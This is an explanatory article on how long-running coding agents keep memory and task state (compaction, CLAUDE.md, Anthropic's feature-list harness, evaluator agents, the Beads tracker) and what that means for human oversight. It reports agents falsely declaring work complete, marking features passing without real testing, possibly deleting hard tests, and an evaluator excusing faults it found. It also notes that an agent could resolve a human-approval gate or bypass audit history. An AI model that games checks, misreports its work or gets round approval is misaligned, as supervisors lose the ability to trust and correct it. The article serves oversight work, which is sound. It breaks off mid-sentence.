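# Memory and task tracking for long-running coding agents, and what they do to human oversight

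## What a coding agent carries between sessions, and what oversight needs

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are among the best known. Developers first used these tools in short sessions while watching the screen. Runs have since grown much longer. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) cites an autumn 2025 announcement in which Anthropic reported more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests.

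Long coding tasks depend on memory, but the model keeps nothing from one session (one continuous run) to the next. Each new session starts with whatever text the surrounding software has stored and reloads. People rely on the same text to learn what an agent did while they were away, so memory is partly a matter of oversight, meaning people's ability to see, understand, stop and correct what an agent does. Text that suits one use may not suit the other. A terse note may be all the agent needs to continue but tell a reviewer almost nothing, and a log complete enough for an investigator may be far too long for the agent to take in.

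### How the loop fills the context window

A language model on its own turns input text into output text and cannot open a file or run a test. The software around it, called the harness, runs the tools that do these things. The harness also calls the model and selects the text the model receives. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a cycle in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete.

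Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a rounding error in an invoicing service. The harness sends the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model calls the search tool, and the harness runs the search, adds the matches to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then calls tools to read a file, edit it and run the tests. The unit tests pass, but the integration tests fail with a connection error. The agent needs several more attempts to find that the integration tests need `make test-int`, the command this project uses to start its test database.

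Each of those steps added text, and nothing in the basic loop removes any. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, the word fragments in which models process language. According to *Stratum* (2026), a design for repository memory, windows grew from 2,000 to 1 million tokens in four years. Long runs still fill them because a simple harness resends the entire history with each call. Fan and colleagues named this buildup of text the "token snowball", according to Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. One of the 13, mini-swe-agent, does nothing to limit the buildup and crashes when the conversation exceeds the window.

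An instruction can stop influencing a coding agent's output before the context window is full. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, illustrates this with a project that has one rule, never to keep session tokens in the browser's localStorage. The agent then reads a long security guide, searches the code, opens several files and takes in a failing test log. When someone later asks for a "remember me" checkbox, the agent writes the token to localStorage, even though the rule is still in the window. This example is not a measurement, but Osmani also describes a steady loss of performance long before the window is full.

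### What compaction and resets do to a fact

Compaction replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary so that the same session can continue. A context reset clears the context window and starts a new agent from a written handover.

Claude Code compacts the conversation automatically as it nears the context window's limit. It summarises the conversation and then, according to Anthropic, re-reads up to five of the files the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently changed. A file above 5,000 tokens comes back only as a path. Compaction works the same way in a window of 1 million tokens but happens later.

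Whether `make test-int` survives compaction depends on where it was recorded. If the agent learned the command by trial and it appears only in the conversation, it survives only if the summary mentions it. An accurate summary such as "fixed rounding in invoice totals, all tests pass" would omit it. If a developer had put the command in CLAUDE.md, an instruction file at the top of the project, the harness would reread that file from disk right after compaction and restore the command word for word. The harness reloads a CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory later, when the agent next opens a file there. Anthropic therefore advises users to move instructions they gave only in conversation into CLAUDE.md.

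Osmani reports that Anthropic found summaries insufficient for very long jobs and turned to full resets, in which the harness ends the session and starts a new one from a structured handover file. Nothing else carries over from the old conversation, so if the file omits the `make test-int` command, the next agent starts without it. The file is also easy for people to inspect, because it is on disk and anyone can check whether the command is there before the next agent starts.

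The ordinary end of a session is like a reset, except that nobody has to write a handover. The next session starts with an empty conversation, plus instruction files and any notes the agent saved. If neither includes the right test command, the new session may well run the wrong tests, hit the same connection error and spend the same steps on it. *Stratum* presents this repeated rediscovery as the main reason to give coding agents a memory.

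Thoughtworks warns that an early plan may survive summarising more reliably than a later correction. In its example, a developer says in chat, days into a job, to drop the invoice export and ship only one feature, but the agent may later report success against the original plan. Osmani likewise describes goals becoming less accurate as harnesses summarise earlier summaries. Both are practitioners' observations without error rates, but it is plausible that corrections are lost more easily, since the original plan tends to recur throughout a conversation and a correction may appear only once.

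Compaction always removes text from the model's view, but Rombaut found that agents differ in whether they keep that text for people to read. Aider overwrites its older messages with the summary. OpenHands keeps every event and inserts a marker identifying which ones the harness should leave out of the model's view, so a person can still replay the session. Gemini CLI adds an extra turn in which the model checks the summary for missing critical information.

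### Where the text lives and who controls it

Five kinds of stored state carry information past the end of a session.

| Store | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md) | Usually people; an agent may draft it or add to it on request | Anyone who can edit the project's files, agents included | Every session, because the harness loads it; colleagues, through the repository |
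| Persistent memory | The agent, or a background process that works from its sessions | Later sessions of the agent; people who open the files | Later sessions; people, if they look |
| Task tracker | Agents and people | Agents and people, as work proceeds | Agents choosing the next task; people checking progress |
| Code history in git | Whoever commits a change | Anyone with write access can add to it; altering old commits takes a deliberate rewrite | Reviewers, other developers, agents |
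| Transcript | The harness, automatically | Depends on storage; any program with the user's rights can edit a plain local file | The harness when it resumes a session; investigators |

Git, the version-control system most software projects use, records each saved change to the code as a commit. Task trackers range from a plain progress file to Beads, a tracker built for coding agents. A transcript holds the full session, including messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code stores the transcript as a plain text file on the user's machine. This makes it easy to read but gives it little protection against alteration. An append-only log is stricter because software can add events to it but cannot change earlier ones.

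Instruction files and persistent memory are less distinct in practice than in the table. In Claude Code, a command generates a first CLAUDE.md from the codebase, and a user can ask the agent to add a line to it. Where a fact is stored depends partly on how the user phrases the request. Anthropic recommends putting build and test commands in CLAUDE.md, but if a user types "remember that the integration tests need `make test-int`", Claude will normally save that in auto memory, the notes it writes for itself.

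That difference affects who sees the sentence. A project's CLAUDE.md is usually committed to git with the code, so a colleague can object to a change in review. Auto memory stays in a directory on one machine. Its owner can open, edit or delete the notes at any time, but a colleague who reviews the resulting code can't see the notes that shaped it.

The stores also expire at different times. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a retention period but keeps memory files until the user or the agent removes them. A note can therefore outlast the only full record of the session that produced it. The note then loses its provenance, the link from a stored statement to the event or source that justified it. This matters little for `make test-int`, because anyone can run the command to check it, but a note such as "the team agreed to skip the security scan on this branch" can't be checked that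 way.

### Which agents write their own memory

Rombaut examined each of the 13 agents at a fixed version and compared them on 12 dimensions, including persistent memory. Five have none: SWE-agent, OpenHands, AutoCodeRover, mini-swe-agent and DARS-Agent. They may save a record of a run, but no later run reads it. Four of them exist mainly to attempt benchmark tasks, which are independent of one another, so they lose little by starting fresh. The lack of memory is more surprising in OpenHands, which developers also use for everyday interactive work.

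Five agents in Rombaut's command-line category have persistent memory, though they implement it differently: Aider, Cline, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and OpenCode. In Cline, the model calls a tool that creates a rule file, and in Gemini CLI it calls one that appends a line to GEMINI.md. Later sessions load these files as instructions. In Codex CLI, a background process selects what to save, using one model to extract memories from recent sessions and another to merge them. OpenCode stores whole sessions rather than selected notes, in a database from which users can resume them.

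Rombaut does not count static instruction files as memory, because the agent never writes or updates them. OpenHands loads project instructions that people wrote, so Rombaut lists it as having no memory. The distinction is useful for oversight because an agent can add to its own memory without anyone reading the addition, while a person who wrote an instruction file had at least one chance to know what it says. Rombaut applies the rule inconsistently, though. Aider's entry consists of user-written configuration and a cache of parsed code, so by the same rule it belongs with OpenHands, which leaves four agents with memory instead of five.

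Of the remaining agents, Prometheus keeps several databases across sessions, and Agentless reuses cached results without learning from earlier tasks. The comparison of memory strategies has no entry for Moatless Tools. One author wrote the study, using language models to navigate the code, and then rechecked 296 claims against the code, confirming 267 and correcting 19. The study leaves out Claude Code, whose source Anthropic does not publish. It describes versions from early 2026 or before, so it is weak evidence for what any one product does today, though it is good evidence for how these designs differ.

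### Four questions about any store

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents whose behaviour depends on stored state, proposes a standard called temporal accountability. A system should be able to record what it knew, when it knew it and why it acted, and people should be able to find and repair stored state that later proves contaminated. This standard mostly concerns past actions, but someone responsible for an agent that will run again also needs to anticipate future ones. That gives four questions to ask of any store: can a person reconstruct what the agent did, learn why it did it, predict what the stored text will make it do next, and undo what it did?

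Reconstructing what an agent did mainly requires transcripts, commits and time to read them. Osmani says that finding the human time to audit 24 hours of autonomous activity is a real problem. Thoughtworks treats the reviewer's attention as a second limit beside the context window, and cites an unnamed industry review in which 61 percent of pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents had no recorded human review. The exact figure deserves caution, but a record gives people little control over an agent if nobody has time to read it.

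An agent's reasons are harder to recover than its actions. A commit may show that the agent changed a rounding function, but it usually omits the two fixes the agent tried and rejected. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (Guo, 2026) notes that this reasoning is in transcripts that disappear when the session ends, and proposes a memory tied to git that reconstructs decisions from several sessions. Guo reports a sufficiency score of 0.83 for these reconstructions, but Guo developed the tool, and the score comes from a single production system of about 50,000 lines. According to Guo, the remaining constraint is getting the reasoning recorded in the first place.

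Anthropic describes both CLAUDE.md and auto memory as context, not enforced configuration. Claude reads the text and tries to follow it, but compliance isn't guaranteed, and Claude may pick arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. A person who has read every line therefore knows what the agent may see but has only a rough idea of what it will do. For an action that must never happen, Anthropic points users to a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model decides.

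Code and memory differ most in how easily they can be undone. A developer can revert a commit, and Claude Code also copies files before editing them. Ding and colleagues point out that the memory layer does not use the rollback already available for code. Suppose the agent itself had created the `make test-int` command and saved a note about it, and the developer then reverted the commit. The command would disappear but the note would remain, so the next session might try to use a command that no longer exists. The survey proposes linking memories to commits, so that reverting a commit also reverts the memory that came from it.

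The gap extends well beyond coding. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored state, but only 27 offer a way to roll it back. None of them reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it takes. The searches deliberately favoured work on governance and recovery, so although the collection is not exhaustive, selection bias more likely raised the count of 27 than lowered it.

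Researchers have begun to build agent memory that keeps a history of changes and can be corrected. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) keeps an append-only log of issues, attempts, fixes and decisions in plain text alongside the code, and lets a new decision explicitly retire an old one. *ChronoMem* (2026) creates a version at each write to memory. After a rollback, every later read behaves as if only the restored version existed, so the agent no longer sees a bad note added after it. A rollback does not undo what the agent has already done because of that note, such as sending a message or deleting a record in another system.

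## Anthropic's progress file and feature list

An agent's memory can also consist of a few ordinary files kept beside the code. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Justin Young, 26 November 2025) describes a harness that keeps a setup script, a progress file and a list of features in the project folder. The agent reads them at the start of each new session, before it does anything else. Osmani thinks a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a shell script and a JSON file.

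### Two ways a long build goes wrong

Anthropic found that without such files, even Opus 4.5, one of the leading coding models of the time, fell short of building a production-quality web app. The model ran in a loop with compaction available and had only a brief request, such as to build a clone of claude.ai, the company's chat website.

The agent often tried to build the whole app at once and filled its context window partway through a feature. It started the next session with half-written code and no notes, and spent much of that session guessing what had happened and getting the basic app to run again. Compaction didn't prevent this, because its summaries didn't always include clear instructions for the next session.

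The other failure usually came later in a project. A new session would see that several features already worked and declare the job done. This is an easy mistake for an agent that starts with no history, since it can tell from the code which features exist but not which ones are missing. This failure is probably worse for a supervisor, because a half-written feature tends to break something visible, while a false report of completion looks the same as a true one until somebody tries the app.

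### What the first session writes

Anthropic calls the first session the initializer agent and the later ones coding agents. The two use the same tools and harness and differ only in their opening prompts.

The initializer writes a script, `init.sh`, that can start the development server. In the invoicing project from the previous section, the script could also include `make test-int`, so that later sessions wouldn't have to rediscover it. The initializer also creates `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what the agents have done, and makes a first git commit that shows which files it added.

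Its largest product is the feature list. The initializer expands the user's request into a file in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. For the claude.ai clone, the file held more than 200 features, each with a description of something the app should do and the steps for checking it. Anthropic's sample entry covers the button that opens a new chat. With its five steps condensed to three, it looks like this:

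```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "New chat button creates a fresh conversation",
  "steps": [
    "Open the main page",
    "Press the button",
    "Confirm that an empty chat opens and is listed in the sidebar"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Every entry starts with `passes` set to `false`, so unbuilt features are visible in the file and hard for an agent in a later session to overlook. A supervisor can also count the remaining entries without relying on an agent's written summary.

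Coding agents may change only the `passes` field. The prompt includes a strongly worded rule against removing or editing tests, because features could then go missing or contain bugs. Without that rule, an agent trying to make every entry pass could delete the difficult ones. Anthropic chose JSON because, in experiments, the model was less likely to improperly change or overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, the lightly formatted text used for most project notes. AI Engineer (2026), in a write-up of a talk by Anthropic staff, adds that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits. The restriction therefore depends on the model following its prompt.

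### How a later session runs

Each coding session begins with a fixed routine. In Anthropic's sample, the agent makes these calls before it touches any code:

```
pwd
read claude-progress.txt
read feature_list.json
git log --oneline -20
```

The first command prints the folder the agent is working in, which is the only place it may edit files. The last command lists the 20 most recent commits. The agent then looks for `init.sh`, starts the development server and tests the app's basic functions. For the claude.ai clone, this meant opening a new chat, sending a message and receiving a reply. If an earlier session left the app broken, the agent finds out before it adds anything new. In the sample, the agent reports that the chat, theme switching, conversation loading and error handling all work, and then returns to the feature list to choose its next task.

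The agent works only on the highest-priority feature that doesn't yet pass. Once the feature works in testing, the agent sets `passes` to `true`, commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file. It should leave the code orderly, documented and free of major bugs, so that it could be merged into the main branch. If a change turns out badly, the agent can use git to return to a working version.

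These files make oversight easier because the commits show what the agent did and the failing entries show roughly what it will do next. Undoing work is also cleaner than with Claude Code's auto memory, where a note can remain after the code it describes is gone. If the agent commits the feature list together with the code, reverting that commit also resets the pass mark. The files are less useful for understanding the agent's reasons, because the routine doesn't require the agent to record the approaches it tried and rejected.

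### What a pass mark is worth

In this design, the agent that writes a feature also tests it and marks whether it works, so `true` means only that the agent judged the feature to work. Anthropic found that Claude tended to mark features as complete without proper testing. It would run unit tests or send requests to the server from the command line, but miss that a feature did not work for someone using the whole app.

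Results improved greatly when the engineers gave Claude a browser automation tool, Puppeteer, and told it explicitly to test as a human user would. Claude still couldn't find some faults. It couldn't see the alert boxes that a browser itself draws, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. A supervisor with little time could start by checking the features that the agent's tools test badly.

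Checking whether an agent obeyed the editing rule is easier than checking whether a feature works. Comparing the current list with the first committed version should show only `false` values changed to `true`. A deleted entry or reworded step would stand out, unless the agent had rewritten the git history.

The harness doesn't make this comparison itself, although it enforces other rules. *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, by the GitHub user ZengLeiPro, reproduces the instructions for the demonstration code that accompanied Anthropic's post. The demo confines file operations to the project folder, and a hook blocks any command not on a short list of permitted ones. The instructions call the feature list the "source of truth", but only a sentence in a prompt protects it.

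Bernstein's *Feature contract*, the documentation of another agent tool, describes a stricter arrangement. Each feature has an acceptance check, and an agent may mark the feature as passing only when that check succeeds. The tool also ties the list to its audit record with a hash, a short code computed from the list's contents that changes if they do, so agents can't remove or weaken an entry unnoticed. The agent no longer judges whether a feature works, but the result is only as reliable as the check. For example, a test that only checks whether a record button lights up when pressed will pass even if the app records no sound.

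### A second agent to judge the first

Young's post left open whether specialised agents for testing and quality assurance would do better than one general coding agent. In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic's Labs team took up that question in *Harness design for long-running application development*. Rajasekaran had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The bias was worst in visual design, which has no pass-or-fail test, but agents also showed poor judgment on some tasks with checkable results.

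Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate grader sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. Using a separate grader does not remove the bias, though, because the grader is also a language model and tends to grade a model's output generously.

An experiment with web page design gives some idea of how well such grades match a person's judgement. One agent built a page, and a second opened it in a browser, scored it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique that the first used for its next attempt. Rajasekaran calibrated the second agent with examples of detailed scores. Over 5 to 15 rounds the scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one.

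The wording of the criteria also affected the pages directly. A phrase about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards one look, so scores may rise partly because the builder has learned what the criteria reward.

A steady series of versions also did not always indicate what the agent would do next. When asked to build a website for a Dutch art museum, the agent had produced a polished dark page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. The harness allowed this change because it told the agent after every critique to either refine its approach or try a different one. Rajasekaran was impressed by the result, but a supervisor who had reviewed the first nine versions is unlikely to have predicted it.

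### Planner, generator and evaluator

Rajasekaran used three agents to build whole applications. The planner turns a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It leaves out detailed technical choices because an early mistake could spread through everything built on it. The generator writes the code in stages called sprints, one feature at a time. The evaluator clicks through the running app with Playwright, another browser automation tool, and tests the server's interfaces and the database's state.

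Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on a contract. The generator writes a file that proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator replies in that file or in a new one, and the exchange continues until they agree. The generator then writes the code, and afterward the evaluator grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below the minimum for its criterion, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed account of the faults.

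The contract corrects a weakness of the November harness, because the agent that does the work no longer decides alone whether it is finished. But people are less involved. According to Rajasekaran, the earlier harness needed a detailed specification from the user, which the planner now writes. The aim was to build complete applications without human intervention, so models set the standard, write the code and grade it, and no person checks their work unless someone chooses to read the files.

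### The game-maker run

Rajasekaran compared the full harness with a single agent on the same one-sentence prompt, using Opus 4.5 for both. The prompt was for a retro 2D game maker with a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects), character behaviours and a mode for playing the finished game.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
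| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Play mode | Characters appeared but did not respond to input | Playable, with faults in the physics and a level that blocked the player |

The single agent's app looked about right when Rajasekaran opened it, and the problem appeared only in play mode. Nothing on the screen showed the cause, so Rajasekaran had to read the code to find that the connection between the characters' definitions and the running game was broken. A supervisor who looked only at the opening screens might have accepted the app.

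In the other run, the planner expanded the one-sentence prompt into 16 features over ten sprints. These included sound effects and music, an AI-assisted level designer and a way to share finished games by link, none of which the prompt had mentioned. The contract for sprint 3, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. The game worked, but a character that jumped onto a platform overlapped with it, and Rajasekaran got stuck at a wall too high to jump over.

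The evaluator's reports from this run are much more informative than a pass mark, because they make specific claims that a developer can confirm or refute by looking at a few lines of code. One criterion required that dragging the mouse fill a rectangle with tiles. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag, and that the code for filling the area existed but did not run properly when the user released the mouse button. When the delete key failed to remove the points where characters enter a level, the evaluator traced the fault to a condition on a particular line. It also found that users couldn't reorder animation frames through the server, because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number.

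The comparison is limited evidence that the evaluator helps. It consists of one run of each kind, and the person who built the harness judged both. The full harness also cost over 20 times as much and ran 18 times as long. Some of the improvement may have come from the planning or from more work, and the comparison can't separate these from the evaluator's effect.

### How the evaluator learned to fail things

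The evaluator performed worse in early runs. Rajasekaran watched it identify real faults, talk itself into thinking they were not serious and approve the work anyway. It also tested superficially and seldom tried unusual cases, so it missed subtler bugs.

Rajasekaran tuned the evaluator by reading its logs, looking for judgements that a person would have made differently and changing its prompt to correct them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems, some awkward interactions and bugs deep inside features that it had not tested thoroughly. Rajasekaran gives no error rate, so a reader can't tell how many faults an approved sprint is likely to contain.

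The early mistakes show why a supervisor needs the evaluator's reasoning as well as its verdict. When the evaluator wrongly approved work, its log contained both the fault and the argument for ignoring it, which someone who saw only the grade would have missed. The tuning also needed a person willing to disagree with the evaluator case by case. That takes less work than testing every feature by hand, but it has to happen before the grades deserve much trust. It probably has to happen again for a new kind of project, since the tuned evaluator reflects one engineer's standards for web apps.

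### Which parts newer models made unnecessary

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that harnesses contain assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own, and warns that these go out of date as models improve. Its example is the context reset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, a behaviour known as context anxiety. Compaction did not fix this because it didn't give the agent a clean start, so Anthropic used resets, even though they made the harness more complicated, used extra tokens and added delays.

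Context anxiety had largely disappeared in Opus 4.5, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. This doesn't mean that compaction is enough by itself, because the March harness also gave the model a specification, a contract for each sprint and an evaluator. In Young's account, the same model fell short when it had compaction but only a brief request to work from.

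To simplify the harness further, Rajasekaran first cut it back radically, but could not reproduce the earlier results or easily tell which parts had mattered. The next attempt removed one part at a time. After Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The planner stayed, because without it the generator started coding before specifying the work and produced an app with fewer features. The evaluator still helped with work at the edge of what the model could do alone, but was no longer needed for easier work.

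Rajasekaran tested the simplified version by asking for a full music production program that runs in a browser.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
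| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints, but it left out some of the program's core functions. The first evaluation was positive about the design but listed features that were only for display. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, the instruments had no control panels and the effects had no visual editors, although the specification called for all of these. The second evaluation found that the record button switched on and off but captured nothing from the microphone. Anthropic's post quotes both evaluations but does not specify which remaining gaps the third build closed.

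The three evaluations found that the program didn't record, and together they cost $10.39, only about 8 percent of the total. The finished program was still far from a professional tool, but it had a working arrangement view, mixer and playback controls, and Rajasekaran used its built-in agent to make a short piece of music entirely by prompting. The evaluator was less useful for judging how the music sounded, because Claude can't hear.

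### Fewer places to stop and look

Rajasekaran judged each part of the harness by its effect on the finished app. That test would not detect whether a part also helped someone follow the work, so removing resets and sprints may have removed points where a person could inspect what the agents were doing. This is an inference from the two designs, as neither post measured how well people could supervise the runs.

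Each reset left a written handover that a person could also read. Resets came often in the November demo, since ZengLeiPro's copy of the instructions gives 5 to 15 minutes for a typical coding session. In the music run, by contrast, the first evaluation came after more than two hours of building. Each of the game-maker run's ten sprints also produced a contract and a graded result, while the music run produced one specification and three evaluations.

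The older harnesses did not stop for approval, however. The demo starts its next session after three seconds unless someone presses Ctrl+C, and the generator and the evaluator agreed on their contracts without human involvement. A supervisor can still open the code during a continuous session, and may be more likely to read three reports than ten.

The contract is harder to replace than the pauses, because it described what the next piece of work would do and how to test it before any code was written. Without sprints, someone who wants to object early has only the planner's specification, which leaves out that detail by design. A developer can restore the pauses by limiting the number of sessions the demo runs, for example to three, then reading the progress file and the commits before deciding whether to let it continue.

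## Beads, a task tracker built for coding agents

Beads is an open-source task tracker that stores tasks in a database, with links that record which tasks must wait for others. Several agents can take work from it at once. By contrast, Anthropic's harness runs one coding agent at a time, and its feature list has no field for which features must come first.

Steve Yegge, a software engineer and blogger, released Beads in October 2025. It came out of a larger TypeScript project that he had scrapped the week before, according to his *Introducing Beads* (2025). He built it by vibe coding, that is, by describing what he wanted and letting a model write the code. Yegge recounts in *The Beads Revolution* that it went from an idea to a published tool with a thousand GitHub stars in six days.

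Yegge complained that agents scattered their plans across markdown files that contradicted one another and went out of date, so a new session couldn't tell which plan was current. An early Beads README also describes agents noticing problems while working on something else and silently ignoring them because they are short of context space. It promises "No more lost work, ever," saying that agents using Beads will file a task for each problem.

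### Tasks, links and the ready set

Agents and people use Beads through a command-line program, `bd`. Each task has a title, a type, a priority from 0 (critical) to 4 (backlog) and a status that moves from open to in progress to closed. Typed links connect the tasks. Beads' *Dependencies and Gates* lists ten types, of which these are the most useful to know:

| Link | Meaning | Holds work back? |
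|---|---|---|
| `blocks` | One task must close before another can start | Yes |
| `parent-child` | A large task contains smaller ones | Only when something blocks the parent |
| `waits-for` | A task waits for all the children of another | Yes |
| `discovered-from` | An agent found this task while working on another | No |
| `supersedes` | This task replaces another | No |

The ready set consists of the open tasks whose blockers are all closed:

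ready = { t : t is open, and every task that blocks t is closed }

The command `bd ready` computes this set, so an agent doesn't have to read the whole list to work out what can start. It also leaves out deferred tasks and tasks waiting at a gate, which is a condition such as a person's approval. The `--explain` option shows what is blocking each waiting task. Beads rejects any link that would create a cycle, because tasks that wait for each other would never become ready.

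Beads identifies each task by a short hash of its title, description, creator and creation time, such as `bd-a1b2`. If tasks were numbered in sequence, two agents creating tasks at the same moment might take the same number. The Beads overview claims that two agents cannot produce the same hash identifier. The Beads FAQ says only that the chance of a collision stays below a fixed threshold, because identifiers grow from three characters to as many as eight.

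Agents can also start on the same task. The documentation of *bd claim*, an add-on by another developer, describes several agents that list the ready tasks at the same time and all pick the top one. Beads now has its own atomic claim, which sets the assignee and status in a single step, so only the first agent to claim a task gets it. According to Beads' *bd heartbeat*, a claim is also a lease that the agent has to renew at intervals. If the agent crashes and the lease runs out, `bd reclaim` makes the task available again.

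Beads stores all of this in Dolt, an SQL database with version control like git's. Every write becomes a commit in Dolt's own history, and `bd dolt push` and `bd dolt pull` share that history through the project's git server. Beads' *JSONL Sync* describes an earlier version that kept tasks in a SQLite database and tracked a text copy in git. The change matters for anyone who wants to undo an agent's work.

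### Five tasks and two agents

Suppose a developer on the invoicing service splits some work into five tasks for two agents, A and B. Beads allows only one writer at a time by default, so the developer runs it in server mode, which allows several.

| Identifier | Task | Waits for |
|---|---|---|
| `bd-4kq` | Store invoice amounts in whole cents | Nothing |
| `bd-9tz` | Fix rounding in invoice totals | `bd-4kq` |
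| `bd-c7m` | Export invoices to a spreadsheet | `bd-9tz` |
| `bd-p2x` | Add integration tests for the export | `bd-c7m` |
| `bd-w5e` | Write a guide to the test commands | Nothing |

All five tasks are open, but only the change to whole cents and the test guide are ready. Both agents run `bd ready --claim`. Agent A's command arrives first and claims `bd-4kq`, which has the higher priority, and agent B gets `bd-w5e`.

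While changing the stored amounts, agent A finds that discounts still use floating-point numbers, which can't represent every cent exactly. It files a new task and records where it came from:

```
bd create "Store discounts in whole cents" --deps discovered-from:bd-4kq
```

Beads gives the new task the identifier `bd-m8r`. A `discovered-from` link holds nothing back, so if agent A left it at that, the rounding task would become ready as soon as `bd-4kq` closed. Another agent could then fix the totals while the discounts that go into them were still inexact. Agent A has to add the dependency itself before it closes its own task:

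```
bd dep add bd-9tz bd-m8r
bd close bd-4kq --reason "Amounts now in whole cents, unit tests pass"
```

The discount task is now the only one in the ready set. The rounding task depends on it, and the export and its tests come later in the same dependency chain. Agent B still has the test guide claimed.

While writing that guide, agent B learns that the integration tests need `make test-int`. It saves the fact with `bd remember`, which stores a note for every later session, and then crashes before finishing the guide.

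The next morning, a new session starts with an empty conversation. In Claude Code, a hook runs `bd prime` at the start of each session. Its output contains the tracker's working rules, a list of commands and Beads' stored notes, so the new agent doesn't have to rediscover `make test-int`. Beads' setup guide, *Claude Code*, puts the workflow text at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The hook runs again after compaction, so the agent still has the note afterward.

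The new agent then runs `bd ready` and claims the discount task. The unfinished guide stays marked as in progress under agent B's name until the lease expires and someone runs `bd reclaim`.

### What a supervisor can learn from the tracker

A supervisor who looked at the tracker that morning could have predicted the new session's first task, because only one was ready. But the ready set doesn't show how an agent will do the work, and it is only as accurate as the links. If agent A had forgotten to link the discounts to the totals, the rounding task would have appeared ready to both the supervisor and the agents. Agents can also add tasks and change links after the supervisor has looked.

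A supervisor can list the tasks in progress by assignee to see who is doing what. According to the Beads guide to coordinating agents, assignees are plain strings and there is no registry of agents. The name "agent-b" on a task therefore shows the name a program used when it claimed the task, but doesn't prove which program it was.

Each task also has a history. Beads' *bd history* describes two views of it, one of the database commits that changed the task and one of its audit events. The history can show, for example, who moved a task back to open and when, as a user's notes, *Beads + Git sync in one fork repo*, point out. A progress file shows this only if an agent happened to write it down or git captured each change.

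The closing note is weaker evidence because it is the agent's own account, like a pass mark in Anthropic's feature list. Agent A wrote "unit tests pass" when it closed `bd-4kq`, and Beads stored the note without running any tests. A note like "Fixed in commit abc123", one of the project's samples, is more useful because a reviewer can inspect that commit.

A closed task may also refer to code that nobody has accepted yet, because an agent can finish its work and close the task while the change is still on a separate branch, waiting for review. Partly for this reason, Beads has gates, which can hold back the next task until GitHub reports that a pull request has merged or that automated tests have passed. The evidence then comes from GitHub rather than the agent.

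A gate can also wait for a person, who releases it with the command `bd gate resolve` and may add a reason such as "Approved by team lead". An agent that can run other `bd` commands could probably run this one too, unless the harness blocks it. A team that needs a person's approval before a deployment should enforce it somewhere the agent can't access, such as the deployment system's permissions.

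The tracker contains more about an agent's progress than about its reasons. Beads has an optional log for answering "why did the agent do that?", which is off by default according to its help text. Programs can add entries to this log but don't change old ones. Advice from Gas City, an orchestration system built on Beads, is to record decisions, discoveries, new blockers and test results rather than every thought. That keeps the tracker readable, but approaches that an agent tried and abandoned will often be missing.

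The move to Dolt has made undoing work harder in one respect. When the task file was in git, one revert could undo a change to a task together with the code, as with Anthropic's feature list. Dolt keeps the tasks in a separate history. If the developer now reverts agent A's change to whole cents, `bd-4kq` stays closed, and the tasks that depended on it can still go ahead unless someone reopens it.

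Dolt can undo mistakes in the tracker with a single command, `dolt reset --hard HEAD~1`, which returns the whole task database to its previous commit. This helps when an agent has reorganised the tasks badly, but it also lets anyone with access to the database remove recent history, so the task history is not an append-only log.

### What compaction and clean-up remove

Old tasks accumulate, and the database grows faster than the task list because every write, including each lease renewal, adds a commit. Beads has several commands for shrinking the database, and they differ greatly in how much evidence they destroy.

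The mildest, `bd admin compact`, replaces the text of tasks that closed at least 30 days ago with a summary meant to be 70 percent shorter, which an agent can write. It shortens the description, design, notes and acceptance criteria (the conditions the task had to meet). To check whether agent A finished `bd-4kq`, a reviewer needs the exact wording of those criteria, because a summary written afterward may describe what the agent did instead of what the developer asked for.

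Beads now archives the original text before this command compacts a task, so the help text's warning that the command discards the original content is out of date or at least too strong. Beads' *bd restore* page explains how to display the archived text or put it back. If an older version of Beads compacted the task without archiving the text, `bd restore` tries to reconstruct it from Dolt's history and can only display the result.

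Other commands remove that history or the tasks themselves:

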